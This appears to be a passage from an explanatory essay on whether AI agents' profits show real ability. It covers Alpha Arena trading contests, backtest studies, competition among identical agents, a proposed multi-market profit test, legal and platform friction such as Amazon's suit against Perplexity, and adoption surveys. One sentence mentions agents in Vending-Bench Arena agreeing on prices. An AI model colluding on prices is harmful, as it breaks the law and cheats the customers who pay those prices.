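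The models could bet on six cryptocurrencies with leverage, which means taking a position larger than the money in the account. In one trade, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about $10,300 and took a position in bitcoin worth about $67,000. After bitcoin rose 2.6%, the position was up $1,756, or 17% of the account. A fall of less than 4% would have led the exchange to close the position automatically, at a heavy loss. With bets like these, small price movements can decide who wins.

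After nine days, DeepSeek V3.1 was up 120% and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was up 80%, according to ForkLog's *DeepSeek Surpasses GPT-5 in Cryptocurrency Trading Competition*. By the end, DeepSeek's gain had shrunk to about 5%, so its early result was weak evidence of trading ability. Qwen won with a gain of 22.3%, according to Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses*. GPT-5 did worst, losing 63% of its money, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also lost money.

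In *Zero alpha* (2025), the data scientist Magnus Ross compared the models with a simulated trader that made random decisions on the same cryptocurrencies, with similar leverage and a similar number of trades. The random trader matched the leading model's mid-contest profit in about 10% of cases. Even that figure overstates the evidence of skill, because Ross picked the leader from six models after seeing the results. Six random traders with independent results would have had a 47% chance of including at least one that did as well. By the end of the contest, most of the profits had vanished, and Ross saw no sign that any of the models had done better than random.

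Nof1 itself had warned that early successes might be luck and that the contest was too short and too small. It also found that trivial changes to the prompt affected how the models traded, so a different prompt might have changed which model won.

### Grok's four wins

In Nof1's next contest, season 1.5, eight models traded US technology stocks for two weeks in four separate competitions, with $10,000 each per competition. ThinkAdvisor reported that the models lost about a third of the money overall and that only six of the 32 results were profitable.

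Four of those six belonged to Grok 4.20, which made money in every competition and gained 12% on average, according to ForkLog's *AI model Grok 4.2 wins Alpha Arena trading tournament*. This is better evidence of skill than anything in the first season. If every model had a 19% chance of a profit in each competition, the rate across all 32 results, and the competitions were independent, the chance that any of the eight would make money in all four would be only about 1%.

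But the four competitions covered the same two weeks and the same kind of stock, so a model that happened to bet in the right direction could profit in all of them. That makes them closer to one trial than to four. The ranking also changed a great deal between seasons. OpenAI's and Google's models were among the heaviest losers in the first season, and newer versions came second and third in season 1.5. The newer versions may have been better traders, or stocks may have suited them better than cryptocurrency, but two contests are too few to tell which.

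In May 2026 Nof1 was preparing a second full season in which the models could search the web and take more time to think, but its founder, Jay Azhang, told Bloomberg that "LLMs can't really make money by themselves". In late November the headline of Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) still referred to two seasons.

### What happens with more runs

Studies that use historical prices can repeat a test many times, which a live contest can't. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026), the most careful of these studies, includes 91 runs of six models. Each run started with a simulated $100,000, and the agent could trade 56 large US stocks once a week. The runs covered the crash and recovery of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rising market of 2026.

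In historical tests, a model may remember what happened. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna (unrelated to the shop agent Luna) how stocks had moved in 2022, without giving it any data. It named the right direction 75% of the time. Wang therefore also ran each period with company names and dates hidden. The agents saw each headline only after it was published, because a backtest that shows the evening's news before the market closes can make a losing strategy look profitable.

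Wang then separated each return into two parts. The first is what anyone would have earned with the same exposure to the overall market and to particular styles of stock, such as fast-growing companies. The remainder, called alpha, could come from skill at picking stocks. None of the 91 runs had an alpha clearly different from zero, and the average was −2.3% a year. The agents' trades were also hardly better than buying or selling a random stock from the same industry on the same day.

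In 2022 every model lost less on average than the S&P 500, which fell by 18.6%, because the agents had kept more than half their money in cash. The same caution made them fall behind a rising market in 2026, so the smaller losses in 2022 are weak evidence of skill. A simple rule that bought rising stocks made more money than any agent in both 2020 and 2026, so Hackaday's spreadsheet script might have been a strong competitor.

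Wang's results also show that a single run is weak evidence of a model's ability. Two runs of the same model over the same period, differing only in their random seed, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. If results are normally distributed, it would take about 14 runs of each model to distinguish two whose true returns differ by five points. That estimate accounts for randomness in the model but not in the market. Alpha Arena ran each model once per competition.

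The strongest systems might do better than the small and medium-sized models in Wang's study, but a study by researchers at Tsinghua University gives some reason to doubt it. Klement's *AI cannot pick stocks* describes the study, in which ten models traded Chinese stocks in a simulation from 2024 to April 2026. Five beat the market index, and one gained 85.3% while the index gained 36.9%. After the researchers removed the effects of market and style, Claude Opus 4.7 had a cumulative alpha of 0.2% and the other nine models had negative alphas.

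Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *When Agents Trade*. They tested several agents in live markets and found that the agents could trade profitably, often beating a strategy of buying and holding. Using GPT-4.1, one agent gained 40.8% on Tesla shares but only 3.8% on shares in the drug company BioMarin. With Claude Sonnet 4, the same agent lost 6.9% on BioMarin. But when several agents, models and assets are tested, some combinations would do well by chance, and a profit on a single stock doesn't show that the agent would profit on the next one.

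If some agents were more skilled than others, the same ones should keep winning. Barton and colleagues checked this in a second group of agents, which traded on Hyperliquid from June to August 2026, mostly with simulated money. An agent's rank in one period barely predicted its rank in the next, so choosing last month's most profitable agent would have been a poor way to find a good one. Nearly all the active agents used the same model, so this result doesn't rule out differences in skill between models.

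### The same agent with more rivals

Even a skilled agent may earn no more than an ordinary return if its rivals are equally skilled. Suppose an agent discovers that dog owners want a folding bowl that doesn't leak. The bowl costs $12 to make and deliver, and the agent sells it for $32. Other sellers using the same agent offer similar bowls at $30, then $25. More sellers enter until the price just covers their costs and an ordinary return on their money. The agents are as skilled as before, but dog owners now get the benefit through lower prices.

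The effect is large even if the sellers don't cut prices. Suppose equal sellers, each starting with $100,000, share a fixed market surplus of $1 million.

| Number of equal sellers | Extra profit for each | Final balance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,100,000 | Pass |
| 10 | $100,000 | $200,000 | Fail |
| 100 | $10,000 | $110,000 | Fail |

A single equal rival would make the agent fail, because each would finish with $600,000. The sellers could protect the surplus by agreeing on prices, as agents did in Vending-Bench Arena, but then the profit would be illegal.

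An agent could make $1 million in its first month, when it has no competitors, and fail a year later without having changed, because 99 other sellers have since subscribed to the same model. Profit shows only how well an agent did against its competitors, just as winning a race shows that a sprinter was faster than the others but not how fast she ran.

Markets already show signs of this crowding. On 1 March 2026, 1,544 of the memecoin accounts that Barton and colleagues studied bought the same token within an hour, at up to 441 purchases a minute. When so many accounts buy at once, the later buyers pay more. Changpeng Zhao, the former head of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, made a similar point about Alpha Arena in CCN's *Best AI for Crypto Profits?* (2025). He argued that a strategy works best if nobody else has it, since otherwise "you are just buying and selling at the same time as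 others". He also acknowledged that users of a popular model could move prices by trading together. That would help those who bought first, if they also sold first.

A serious problem with using profit to recognise AGI is that profit depends on how many other people have bought the same software, while a system's general intelligence shouldn't. If excellent agents became cheap and common, they might put most human sellers out of business, yet none of them could multiply its money by ten. The test works best while the agent's rivals are still mostly human, because profit then shows how the agent compares with people.

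### A fairer profit test

Defenders of the profit test can answer most of these objections by repeating the test. Many attempts would reduce the effect of luck, and a comparison with human teams selling in the same markets would show how much of the profit came from easy conditions. The following design would need 90 attempts.

- **Markets and dates.** Organisers choose ten markets, such as pet supplies in Germany and stationery in Japan. They start three rounds in each, six months apart, which makes 30 rounds.
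- **Teams.** Each round has an AI agent, a team of experienced human sellers, and a simple program that picks products at random and follows a fixed pricing rule. Each starts with $100,000 and has six months.
- **Rules.** All teams must invent and sell a product legally and pay their own costs, including computing. The organisers freeze the model and its scaffold, register every attempt in advance and publish all the results.

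If an agent with no skill has at most a one-in-ten chance of passing each round, it would pass at most three of the 30 rounds on average. Its chance of passing eight or more would be under 1% if the rounds were independent, so eight is a reasonable pass mark. An agent with a 50% chance of passing each round would almost certainly reach it. Running the simple program in the same markets tests the one-in-ten assumption by measuring how often an unskilled seller succeeds there.

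The organisers would also compare the AI's final balance with the human team's in each round. Both would face the same demand and the same outside competitors, so a boom in pet supplies would help both. If the AI and the humans were equally good, the AI would finish ahead in about 15 rounds and have about a 2% chance of finishing ahead in 21 or more. This comparison would be informative even if nobody reached $1 million. Barton and colleagues made a rougher comparison for their Hyperliquid agents. Over one week, 15% of the agents made money, compared with 53% of human traders with accounts of a similar size.

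Using ten markets also reduces the risk that success depends on local conditions. Eight passes spread over seven markets would be good evidence of broad business skill. If nine passes came from only three markets, the agent might just suit those markets, and the rounds would be too closely related for the 1% figure to hold. Each market should have only one copy of the agent at a time, because identical copies would probably choose similar products and compete.

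The organisers could measure the effect of competition by running the same frozen agent again a year later. If the agent and the human teams both earned less, the market had probably become harder for everyone. If only the agent earned less, rival sellers had probably begun using similar AI. The organisers should report a pass with its date and a list of markets, because it measures the agent against the sellers of that time.

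The main drawbacks are time and money. The 90 teams would need $9 million in capital, much of which they might lose, and the human sellers would have to be paid. The three rounds would take 18 months, by which time the developer would probably have released a better model. A company that wanted a quicker answer could run the whole test at once in 30 different markets, but a single recession or change in tariffs could then affect every result.

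## How much of the shortfall is friction and not lack of ability?

Luck and competition can raise or lower an agent's profit, while deployment friction mostly lowers it. People disagree about how much of the gap between AI's test scores and its earnings comes from friction.

On one view, AI systems could already do far more paid work, but law, habit and the effort of fitting AI into existing firms hold them back. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey report from the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), describes the limiting factor as increasingly "the organization's ability to absorb change". Narayanan and Kapoor also give friction a large role in their argument about slow diffusion. On the other view, the systems still lack reliability and judgement, and firms are right not to hand over the work. Jay Azhang reached roughly this conclusion about trading after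 watching models lose money in Alpha Arena.

If the second view is right, removing the legal and organisational obstacles would mostly release mistakes.

### Trading without a legal identity

Suppose an agent tries to sell the folding dog bowl by itself. It isn't a legal person, so it can't own the bowls, sue a factory that ships defective ones, or be sued when a hinge injures a dog.

An AI agent can negotiate, and most US states recognise contracts that software concludes without a human checking them, but these contracts bind the person or company using the software. US banks must record a customer's name, address and identification number before opening an account, and an agent can't supply these for itself. Online marketplaces run similar checks on sellers. Landlords want tenants they can take to court if the rent stops, and an agent can't be sued.

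Liability falls on whoever deploys the agent. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

An ordinary company can get around nearly all of these obstacles by owning the account and signing the lease while the agent makes the decisions, as Andon Labs did for its shop in San Francisco. Registering a company is cheap, and if an agent could reliably turn $100,000 into $1 million, plenty of people would sign for it in exchange for a share of the profit. The need for a human signature therefore probably doesn't explain the lack of such businesses.

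Liability is harder to avoid, because an owner who bears the losses has good reason to check the agent's purchases and veto the bad ones. Each veto is a human decision, so liability makes the agent less likely to pass the test without human help, even when the law allows everything the agent tries to do. But an owner would check less if the agent made fewer mistakes, so some of this friction comes from lack of ability.

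### Amazon against Perplexity

Websites can also object to an agent acting for a real customer. Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, has an assistant that can log into a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that the assistant broke Amazon's terms of service and didn't identify itself as an AI agent, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Amazon also claims that Perplexity had agreed to pause agentic shopping in 2024, then resumed it with the assistant disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*.

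Amazon said it was concerned about security. Perplexity suggested another motive, that AI agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Both could be true. If Perplexity is right, some friction will last even after people get used to agents, because platforms make money by preserving it.

A district court barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon on 9 March 2026, reasoning that customers' permission wasn't enough without Amazon's own. The Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended the order about a week later, as SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity's AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026) reported, and overturned it on 4 August. This was the first time a federal appeals court had applied the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against unauthorised access to computers, to AI agents, according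 to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The judges found that the user directing the assistant is the one accessing Amazon's computers, and that Perplexity probably isn't.

On 10 September the appeals court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Perplexity can therefore keep shopping on Amazon for its users. The ruling covers only the preliminary ban, so Amazon can still argue its full case in the district court.

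The ruling removes less friction than it might seem to. It depends on a user directing the assistant, which is less true of an agent that runs a business for months with hardly any instructions. The ruling also concerns laws on computer access, and doesn't require Amazon to make its website easy for agents to use. The case is about buying, whereas the agent in Suleyman's test has to sell.

Still, this is a clear example of friction holding back a capable system, since Amazon is unlikely to have gone to court over an assistant that couldn't place an order. But placing an order is one of the easiest parts of running a business.

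### Payments by agents

Other companies have been making it easier for agents to buy things. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced a payment standard called x402. In September, Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol, and OpenAI and the payments company Stripe released the Agentic Commerce Protocol.

All three address the problem that online payment systems are normally designed for a person at the checkout. If an agent pays by card and the customer later complains, the bank can't easily tell whether the customer changed their mind, the agent made a mistake or a thief was involved. Google's protocol replaces the click on "buy" with digitally signed permissions, called mandates. A customer might sign one that allows the agent to spend up to $80 on a dog bed. After the agent buys one, the shop and the bank can use the signed record to check that the purchase stayed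 within the limit.

OpenAI and Stripe's protocol gives the seller a payment token that works only for that seller and up to a set amount, so the agent never has to share the card number. With x402, a program sends a request to a website, receives a price, pays in digital currency and repeats the request. The program doesn't need a bank account, though somebody still has to put money in its wallet.

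None of these protocols makes the agent a legal person or lets it bear a loss. The organisers of live trials had also already solved by hand the payment problem that the protocols address. Luna and Bottleneck Labs' agent could both pay by card, but neither succeeded. Smoother payments would help an agent that already buys well, but would also let one that buys badly spend its money faster.

### What the adoption surveys measure

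An AI system that works inside a company doesn't need its own bank account or lease, but it faces other obstacles, such as old software, records scattered across departments, and managers who won't let it act without approval. The main evidence on these obstacles comes from surveys of firms, which mostly measure how far AI has spread and reveal little about why.

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey samples about 1.2 million businesses and asks each of them to respond every 12 weeks for a year. From November 2025 to February 2026 it included extra questions on AI, and about 117,000 businesses replied, a response rate of around 10%. Between November and January, 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when larger employers are given more weight (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*). The share of firms had reached 22% by the end of July 2026 (Tran,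 2026, *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*).

These figures can't be compared with earlier ones because the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025. It had asked whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services", and it now asks about use in any business function. The reported share of firms using AI then jumped from about 10% to 20%. *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (Garcia Luna, 2026) attributes most of the jump to the broader question.

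The question also counts any use in the past two weeks, so a florist who asks a chatbot for a slogan counts as much as an insurer that processes claims with AI. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 small-business owners who had been through the bank's training programme. In August 2026, 86% of them used AI, but only 18% of those users had fully integrated it into their core operations. These owners aren't typical of small businesses, but it is probably common for businesses to use AI without relying on it.

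A rise from 18% to 22% could mean that firms are slow to adopt a capable technology, or that they are sensibly slow to adopt an unreliable one. Their reasons for not using AI are more informative. North Carolina's commerce department published the answers that the state's firms gave to the Census questions. Smith, writing for the department, found that the answers closely track national results.

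| Reason for not planning to use AI | Share of these firms |
|---|---|
| Not applicable to the business | 63% |
| Lack of knowledge | 22% |
| Privacy or security | 22% |
| Technology not mature enough | 13% |
| Too expensive | 7% |
| Lack of skilled staff | 6% |

Only 13% blamed the technology outright, which seems to point to friction, but "not applicable" could reflect either friction or a lack of ability. A roofer who gives that answer may be right that AI can't fix a roof, while an accountant who gives it may never have tried AI on a tax return. The survey would be more informative if it included a question about which tasks these firms had tested.

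Firms seem to carry out their plans to start using AI. In the winter they expected use to reach 22% within six months, and it did. If many had run into unexpected obstacles, the figure would probably have been lower, although new users could have replaced firms that gave up.

### Flat earnings at McKinsey's respondents

Tinkoff and colleagues surveyed 1,719 people at companies and other organisations between 4 May and 8 June 2026. They found that 37% attributed at least some of their organisation's operating profit (before interest and taxes) to AI, about the same as the 39% that Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025) reported in the previous year's survey. In the same period, the share of large organisations expanding their use of AI agents rose from 27% to 40%.

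Respondents were asked only whether AI had any effect, so the share reporting one could stay flat while the effect grew at firms that already had one. That probably doesn't fully explain the flat share, because the share who attributed 5% or more of profit to AI and described its value as significant also stayed at about 6%. Respondents also estimated the effect themselves, and few companies keep accounts that separate AI's contribution from everything else.

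Eight in ten respondents said that AI had made them more productive. This may mean that friction keeps the benefit from reaching company profits, but people can be wrong about their own productivity. Even a real saving may not help, since an hour saved on drafting adds nothing to profit if the employee spends it checking the draft.

McKinsey's best evidence for friction comes from its 92 "high performers", the 6% of respondents with the largest gains. Nearly three-quarters of them had fundamentally redesigned their work around AI, compared with a quarter of other respondents. If redesigning work causes the gains, the way the other firms are organised is holding them back. But the gains could also have led to the redesign, since a firm where AI works well has a much better reason to reorganise around it. McKinsey sells advice on reorganising companies, so it has an interest in the first explanation.

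Firms were much worse at predicting job cuts than at predicting their use of AI. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had. Managers may have found that AI couldn't do the jobs, or that dismissing people was harder than they had thought.

### Why much more code becomes a few more releases

AI faces few legal obstacles in software development, and the field's records show where the gains from AI disappear. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work beside the developer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task.

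The table shows the estimated combined effect of adopting all three, with output before adoption set to 1.

| Stage of production | Output after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with further effort, much of it human. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by *A* and people work as much as before, the next stage's output is multiplied by:

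*G* = [*θA*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Here *θ* measures how much a stage depends on what it receives from the previous one, and *σ* measures how easily that material can replace effort at the new stage. A *σ* below 1 means a large increase in one helps little without more of the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate *σ* at 0.25, which makes *ρ* equal to −3. If *θ* were 0.5, doubling the code would raise the next stage's output by 21%, and even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%.

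The need for human review seems to reflect limited ability as well as friction. The study's model includes a number for how much AI output a person can approve per hour of reviewing. If that number were infinite, nobody would need to review anything and the AI would have automated the stage completely. Developers review AI's code largely because it may contain mistakes, so a more reliable AI should need less review. Some review would remain because company rules require it or because a customer wants a person to be accountable. The study measures the review bottleneck without separating these causes.

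Since mid-2025 more new apps have come out, especially in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't increased in any of the four marketplaces Demirer and colleagues studied. The extra apps may be poor, or good ones may be hard to find. The researchers say they can't tell which from their data. They also couldn't measure software quality directly or include most of the software that companies write for internal use.

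### Removing the obstacles one at a time

The trials described earlier are more useful for this question, because their organisers removed obstacles that firms in a survey still face.

| Evidence | Obstacles removed | Obstacles remaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | Law, banking, colleagues | Difficult simulated suppliers and customers | Best agent makes about a quarter of the estimate for a good strategy |
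| Remote Labor Index | Law, finding and talking to clients | Awkward design software | 15.8% of projects acceptable |
| Andon Market | Lease, bank account, payroll | Real customers, suppliers and staff | Loss |
| GitHub study | Most legal obstacles | Review, release, finding users | 180% more commits, 30% more releases |
| Census and McKinsey surveys | None | All | 22% of firms use AI, 37% of respondents see any effect on profit |

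The Remote Labor Index result is the hardest to explain by friction, because the best model fails most projects even though no company has to reorganise to use it. Vending-Bench also suggests a lack of ability, but this evidence is weaker now that the best agents run the machine steadily for a simulated year. Changing the law would not improve the results on either test, though a better scaffold might.

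At Andon Market, people supplied the signatures, which removed one kind of friction but not others, such as customers who dislike phoning an AI to ask for a price. But Luna's scheduling and ordering mistakes had nothing to do with leases or banks, so legal obstacles explain very little of what went wrong there. They might explain much more of the shortfall for an agent that made good decisions.

Inside firms, it is much less clear how much of the shortfall is friction and how much is lack of ability. A company could use AI for a lot of drafting and bookkeeping without trusting it to run anything, and the 63% that call AI "not applicable" must include many that could use it this way.

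### The best reply from each side

Defenders of the friction view can reply that these trials give AI a human's job and a human's tools. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners stopped arranging machines around a central steam engine. An AI that fails as a freelancer might still do most of the work in a firm designed around it, with clean records, automatic checks and people handling the exceptions. Project Vend gives this some support, since Anthropic credited much of the shop's recovery to a simple rule about checking costs before making an offer. The trials also often used models that were months behind the best available.

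Those who blame lack of ability can reply that a start-up founded in 2026 has no old habits to overcome. It can organize everything around AI from its first day, and investors would gladly fund it. If friction inside old firms were the main problem, start-ups with hardly any employees should be quickly taking those firms' customers. A few may be doing so quietly, but in the app marketplaces, where anyone with a laptop can start a business, the number of products has risen sharply while use has not. The need for "automatic checks and people handling the exceptions" also implies that the AI isn't reliable enough to work alone.

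This second reply is stronger for the profit test and for the charter's phrase "highly autonomous", because both concern what a system can do without people compensating for its weaknesses. The friction view is more useful for forecasting what happens to jobs, since AI can change a job a great deal without doing all of it.

An experiment could decide between the two views by changing the model and the obstacles separately. Researchers could take 40 similar bookkeeping practices and divide them at random into four groups. Half would use last year's model and half the newest. Within each half, some would keep their present routines, while others would rebuild them around the AI, with access to every record and permission to act. After a year, the researchers would compare how much correct work each group had completed per hour of human time. These invented results show what to look for:

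| | Old model, old routines | Old model, new routines | New model, old routines | New model, new routines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friction is the main cause | 100 | 180 | 105 | 190 |
| Ability is the main cause | 100 | 105 | 180 | 190 |
| Each limits the other | 100 | 105 | 105 | 190 |

The deciding test is to keep the old model and change only the routines. If performance improves, the model already had the ability. In the bottom row, changing only the routines or only the model achieves little, so the shortfall can't be divided into a percentage due to friction and a percentage due to lack of ability. Demirer and colleagues' low estimate of *σ* makes that outcome quite plausible, at least for software.
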